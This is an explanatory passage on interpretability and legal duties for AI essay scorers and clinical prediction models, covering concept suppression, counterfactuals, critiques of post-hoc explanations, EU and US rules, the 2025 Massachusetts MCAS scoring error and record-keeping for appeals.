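Scoring each sentence is another way to divide a grade among the parts of an essay, although sentence scores, like highlights, can't show what the essay leaves out. In *Through the Sentence Lens*, Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026) removed parts of essays to turn overall grades into approximate sentence scores, then trained models on those scores. Most of these models matched an ordinary scorer on language quality, but on content the approach worked better for prompts with shorter texts. This fits the difference between criteria that apply to specific places in the text and criteria that don't.

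### Suppressing unwanted concepts in a clinical model

EssayCBM starts from concepts that people chose. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, instead looked for concepts inside an existing model and removed the ones it shouldn't use. Their models read discharge notes from intensive care patients and predicted which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The method, CAST, works like this:

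1. A sparse autoencoder, like the one in the Alzheimer's study, splits the model's internal state at each token into 8,192 or more possible features.
2. A language model reads the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.
3. If it labels a feature as an artefact of formatting or anonymisation, unrelated to death, in three separate runs, the feature goes on a list for suppression.
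4. The program subtracts the listed features from the internal state and trains the later layers of the model on the result.

If hₜ is the internal state at token t, zₜⱼ the strength of feature j there and wⱼ the direction that represents the feature, the corrected state is

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼwⱼ

where the sum covers only the listed features. Everything else passes through unchanged, including information that the autoencoder failed to capture.

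After training, the program estimates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction:

Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ (gₜ · wⱼ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the log-odds of death with respect to the corrected state. A positive A means the feature pushed the prediction towards death. The formula attributes the prediction to concepts instead of words, and it approximates the effect of removing the feature. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked features almost exactly as real removals did, with a correlation of 0.976.

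The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients when few of them die. Random ranking would score about 0.04. Mu and Chen also tried deleting the artefacts from the notes before training. The last column gives results for two types of autoencoder.

| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from the text | Features suppressed |
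|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 and 0.246 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.236 and 0.236 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 and 0.251 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.236 and 0.252 |

Suppression consistently helped ClinicalBERT, which reads a note in short chunks. Suppression helped Longformer, which reads much longer passages at once, in two cases and hurt it in two. In the top row, deleting the artefacts from the text worked almost as well as suppression.

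The reported contributions look mostly sensible. Palliative care and worsening lung disease pushed predictions towards death, while walking independently pushed them away. But "discharge mentions" also lowered the predicted risk considerably, even though every patient in the dataset had been discharged. This looks like the kind of documentation signal CAST is meant to remove. Palliative care raises a different problem, because it partly reflects what the doctors already expected.

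Suppression is meant to prevent failures at other hospitals, but Mu and Chen had notes from only one. No clinician checked the labels. The later layers might also learn to recover the suppressed information from related features, so it would be worth editing the artefacts in new notes to see whether the predictions still change.

### What change would alter the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For an essay that got a 4, it might read "With a reply to one objection, this would have scored 5." The usual aim is to find the smallest such change. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual makes a claim about one specific edit, so anyone with access to the model can check it by making the edit and running the model again. Even if the model itself suggested the change, someone still has to test it, several times if the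 output varies.

A program may have to try many edits to find a counterfactual, and a person or second model has to keep the text natural. The smallest change that alters the result can also be unhelpful or even harmful. If adding "critics may object" is enough to raise a grade, the explanation teaches the student to exploit the scorer, although it would be useful to an auditor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a counterfactual may not be clinically useful if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification.

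Patients may also mistake a statement about the model for medical advice. A model may predict a lower risk when blood-pressure tablets are removed from a record, because people who take them tend to have high blood pressure, but a patient who stopped taking them would be in more danger. Clinicians should check that a suggested change would improve the patient's health, just as examiners should check that it would improve the essay. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, which lets a company choose one that makes it look good.

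### Two arguments against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* rejects adding explanations to a model after it has been built. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, and one that doesn't is wrong in some cases, which the user can't identify. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful variables. A few rules about age and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. In Rudin's view, nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

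One reply is that an explanation can be true without reproducing the model's computation. "Deleting this sentence lowers the score by 0.4" is a complete claim that anyone can test. But this reply defends only narrow claims about influence, not a heat map presented as the reason for a grade.

Another reply is that essays and clinical notes don't come as meaningful variables. EssayCBM needs a neural network to produce its eight scores, so its interpretable formula depends on inputs from a black box. This is still an improvement, because graders can check a score for thesis clarity more easily than a hidden state. A board can measure the effect on accuracy by training both kinds of scorer on the same essays. If the interpretable scorer is much less accurate, more of its clear explanations will be for wrong grades.

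Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, object to explaining individual decisions to clinicians and patients. A heat map shows where in an image or text the model found something important, but not what it found there. Doctors tend to assume that it found what they would have found. The explanation can also be wrong, so doctors can't use it to certify the diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that thorough testing on many different groups of patients protects patients better. Doctors already accept some medicines because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

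They make an exception for developers and auditors, who can use explanations to find faults across many cases. Attributions exposed faults in the image system that relied on "how" and "bricks", and in the Japanese scorer that penalised "Western culture" under the wrong criterion, although the accuracy figures for both looked acceptable. Developers also have time to confirm a suspicion with edits, while a doctor with a patient waiting usually doesn't.

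Testing also has limits because it requires known right answers. In medicine, later tests or the course of the illness often supply them. For essays, the right answer is whatever the graders decided, so if they reward length, a model that does the same will pass. An average result may also be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for a patient with a rare combination of diseases. A heat map doesn't show whether the model is right about that patient either, and it would be safer to refer the case to a specialist.

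Ghassemi and colleagues' argument for relying on validation rather than explanations of individual predictions is strongest for diagnosis, because hospitals can compare predictions with what later happened to patients. Rudin's proposal to use inherently interpretable models is more promising for essay scoring, because a rubric already divides the grade into parts that graders can check.

| Who needs the explanation | What fits best | What to check first |
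|---|---|---|
| Developer looking for faults | Attributions to words or concepts, compared across many cases | Whether editing the suspicious text changes the output |
| Examiner reviewing a grade | A score for each criterion, with the relevant passages | Whether trained graders agree with each criterion score |
| Clinician deciding whether to rely on an output | Error rates for similar patients, with source passages beside each statement | Whether the model works on recent patients at this hospital |
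| Student or patient asking what could change | A short written reason and a realistic counterfactual | Whether the change alters the output, and whether an expert would recommend it |
| Auditor looking for improper influence | Paired tests and edits the auditor chose, with attributions as leads | Whether the inspected model is the one in use |

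## Legal duties and appeals

European and American rules mostly require that a reviewer or the affected person can understand an output well enough to question it. They don't require heat maps or any other particular form of explanation. The legal duties of a school, employer or hospital depend on where it is, what its system is for and when the system went on sale.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

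The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One of the two ways a system can enter this class is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list includes AI "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted in Media & Learning, 2026), so it normally covers a program that grades real essays. Such systems are included because they may determine the course of a person's education and career, according to the European Commission's *Recital 56* page. Annex III also covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

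Medical software is usually classed as high-risk through product law instead. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the product must require assessment by an outside body before sale, and names the Medical Devices Regulation as one of the laws involved.

A system used for a purpose listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a minor task. The Act's example is a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from an established grading pattern. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) have a separate section on evaluating learning outcomes, but guidelines don't bind the courts.

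According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, an essay scorer therefore doesn't have to meet these duties.

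Systems put on the market before the duties start have even longer, because the duties apply to them only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged scorer from 2027 indefinitely, but a state exam board could use it after that date only if it complied. For commercial scorers, when the duties apply may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design.

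### Transparency and human oversight

Article 13 of the Act governs what a system's developer must tell the organisation that uses it. That organisation must be able to interpret the output, and the instructions must describe any features that help explain it. A heat map could be one such feature, but the instructions must also cover accuracy and known risks.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system's design must enable the people who supervise it to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, and to override it.

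A heat map is an obvious candidate for an interpretation tool, but displaying one wouldn't show that supervisors can interpret the model's output correctly. In the study of confidentiality agreements, when the model was wrong, people who saw highlights were right less often than those who didn't. If an exam board found the same in its own trial, it would struggle to defend the highlights as a safeguard against over-reliance.

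The organisation using the system must also ensure that supervisors have "the necessary competence, training and authority", a rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. An examiner who can see that a grade is wrong but may not change it lacks the necessary authority, however good the explanation is.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The request goes to the organisation that made the decision, so a student would ask the exam board rather than the software company for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements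 of the decision.

To explain the system's role, the board would have to state, for example, that the model proposed a 4 and that an examiner read the essay and confirmed it. Highlights don't show this. They also don't show the rubric's criteria, which are presumably among the main elements of a grade, so they could at most illustrate the explanation.

Many patients fall outside Article 86 because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. If diagnostic software is high-risk solely as a medical device, the patient has no right under this article. Emergency triage is covered because Annex III lists it.

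It is less clear when people can start using the right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendment didn't change that date. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is among those postponed to December 2027. An exam board could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so it doesn't owe anyone an explanation. The exemption for older systems would support the board, since its wording covers the whole regulation and not just the postponed duties. A student could reply that the legislators postponed specific parts of the Act but not this right. The text supports both arguments, so a student who wants an explanation now should also rely on data-protection law and the board's own appeal rules.

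Commentators disagree about how much Article 86 adds. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc predicts that the practical impact will be limited, because the right is secondary to the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

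### The GDPR and the ruling on meaningful information

The GDPR, the European Union's main data-protection law, already applies to many of these decisions. It covers exams because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written answers are personal data.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under the third, which public exam boards are most likely to use, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data generally also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest grounded in law.

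Whether a decision is solely automated can be hard to judge. If a teacher reads the essay and decides the grade, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Under guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, which are influential but not binding, a person's rubber-stamp approval doesn't count as real involvement. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU found in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a screening company's score might count if employers nearly always follow it, but that would extend the ruling to a new setting.

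Article 15 entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied suggested very good credit, but the assessment had classed the customer as unable to pay.

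The court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Several parts of the ruling bear on attributions:

- **The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".** This resembles faithfulness. A plausible heat map that misrepresents the model would have the same defect as the credit agency's account.
- **It must be concise and intelligible.** The court ruled out a bare mathematical formula, and also a detailed description of every step. A list of 600 token scores would probably fail for the same reason.
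- **It must show which personal data the system used.** Highlights can help here, although a sentence with a score near zero may still have influenced the output together with another.
- **It may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result.** The court left this for the Austrian court to decide in the case of credit profiling.

The last point favours deletion tests and counterfactuals over other attributions. A statement such as "Without the third paragraph, this essay would have scored 3" describes how a change in the data would alter the result. A Shapley value of +0.7 doesn't, because it averages over many altered versions of the essay. However, the ruling doesn't deal with free text. A credit profile has a limited number of variables, but an essay can be changed in countless ways, so the board would still have to choose which changes to report.

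The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket rule is not allowed.

### American rules for clinical software and tests

The United States has no general counterpart to these rights. In medicine, explanations help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

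The FDA's current guidance on the exemption dates from January 2026 and, unlike the law it interprets, is not binding. It recommends describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. The FDA considers independent review unrealistic when a decision is urgent.

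Suppose a program recommends antibiotics and highlights "fever" and "raised white-cell count" in the patient's note. The clinician can check both facts, but the highlights don't show why those facts justify antibiotics or how well the program works on similar patients. Links to the treatment guideline and the validation results would help more. Software is still legal if clinicians can't independently review the basis for its recommendations, but its maker may have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

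For exams, the main professional rules are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists published in 2014. States and testing companies often follow them, although they are not law. When a computer scores complex answers, the standards call for documenting its accuracy, what answers at each score level look like, and the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. They also call for testing organisations to monitor scoring quality, correct systematic errors, and issue corrected reports when they find a material mistake.

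Highlights for a single essay don't meet any of these requirements, but attributions from many essays could be part of the evidence about what the scorer responds to, alongside the usual validation of scores.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would highlighted text be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III systems, August 2028 for medical devices | No, but it may help if supervisors can interpret it correctly |
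| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies since August 2026, with unclear effect before December 2027 | No, it leaves out the system's role and the criteria |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Binding | Not alone, though faithful deletion results may supply part of the explanation |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Binding law with non-binding guidance | No, the clinician also needs the medical basis and validation results |
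| American testing standards | Professional rules | No, they require evidence about the scorer as a whole |

The last column is interpretation, since none of these rules mentions highlighted text.

### What an appeal needs

A student who appeals against a grade needs to know which criterion the board applied and which evidence it used, and needs a way to show an error. An attribution supplies part of the evidence and can suggest where an error lies, but the criterion has to come from the rubric. The board also has to provide a person with the power to change the result.

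Suppose an essay gets a 4. The heat map gives −0.5 to a paragraph that answers an objection, even though the rubric rewards this. The student points this out, and the board replaces the paragraph with neutral text of the same length. The expected score rises from 4.1 to 4.6, which supports the student's suspicion that the model penalised the paragraph.

This still doesn't settle the grade, so a second examiner should read the essay with the rubric. The examiner shouldn't see the model's score or the highlights, since either could influence the new grade. The board should change the result if the examiner gives the essay a 5, but the grade stands if the examiner gives it a 4 because the paragraph misunderstands the objection. The board should then check whether the model also penalises good replies in other essays.

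A student should be able to appeal by arguing that the grade doesn't fit the rubric, without having to find a fault in the heat map. Highlights can't show that the scorer failed to account for a missing conclusion or gave too little credit for the argument as a whole. In the invented CV with two clues to the applicant's gender, deleting either clue alone changed nothing, so even an accurate explanation could have shown the applicant no error to cite.

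Highlights may help a patient most by exposing errors in the record. If they mark "possible pneumonia" in a copied note, the patient or a clinician may remember that a scan ruled it out. Under the GDPR, the patient can ask the hospital to correct inaccurate data. The clinician should reconsider the diagnosis immediately, and others can find out later how much the sentence influenced the model.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

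A scoring error in Massachusetts's MCAS tests came to light in the summer of 2025, after the state sent preliminary results to school districts. NBC10 Boston reported that an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed, while reading third-grade students' essays, that some of the scores didn't fit the essays. The teacher told the principal, who told the district, which alerted the state education department.

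An assistant superintendent then read about 1,000 essays. One had received a 0 when it seemed to deserve 6 points out of 7, and others had apparently lost a point for lacking quotation marks around passages from the reading text. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, eventually found and rescored about 1,400 essays with wrong scores, and the state corrected the data in August. The errors affected at least one essay in each of 145 districts.

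As a safeguard, the contractor already had people give a second reading to 10% of the essays scored by AI. If those essays were a random sample, they should have included about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores. Perhaps the fault arose after the second readings, or the discrepancies looked like ordinary disagreement between graders, but we can't tell from the public account.

The state attributed the error to a temporary technical problem. Highlights might not have revealed it. If a program attached the wrong score to an essay after the model had graded it, a faithful attribution would explain the model's score, not the one the student received. Scoring the essay again and comparing the result with the recorded score would be a better test. In Lowell, the safeguards that worked were a teacher's access to both the essays and the scores, and the time the state had set aside for districts to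 report discrepancies before the results became final.

The correction also applied to students who hadn't complained. A scorer can repeat the same mistake across thousands of essays, so the board should search for similar cases after a successful appeal.

### Records for each decision

To investigate an appeal, a board has to know what the system did at the time. If it computes the attribution months later with a newer model, it explains a different model's output. It should therefore save the following when it makes the decision:

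| Record | Example for one essay |
|---|---|
| Input | The essay exactly as the model read it, including any errors from transcription |
| Model version | Name and version, scoring prompt, settings and date |
| Output | Chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for grades 3, 4 and 5, and the grade sent to the student |
| Target | Expected score |
| Baseline | The essay with one sentence deleted and the gap closed |
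| Method | Single deletions, with the number of runs and the result of each |
| Test results | The latest faithfulness test for this model version, and the variation between repeated runs on this essay |
| Reviewer's action | The reviewer's own grade, what the screen showed, the final grade, the reason for any change and the time spent |

The individual results matter because a company may withdraw a commercial model before the appeal, making it impossible to repeat the runs. Saving both the model's output and the delivered grade would reveal any error introduced between them.

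Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for an exam with a longer appeal period, so the exam board should keep the logs until every appeal is over. It also needs to set a date for deleting the logs, because the GDPR doesn't allow it to keep personal data longer than necessary.

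Reviewers' actions are worth examining across many decisions. If 10% of a model's grades are wrong and reviewers approve all 1,000 they see, they have let about 100 errors through. That record would also make it hard for the board to argue that people, rather than the model, were deciding the grades.
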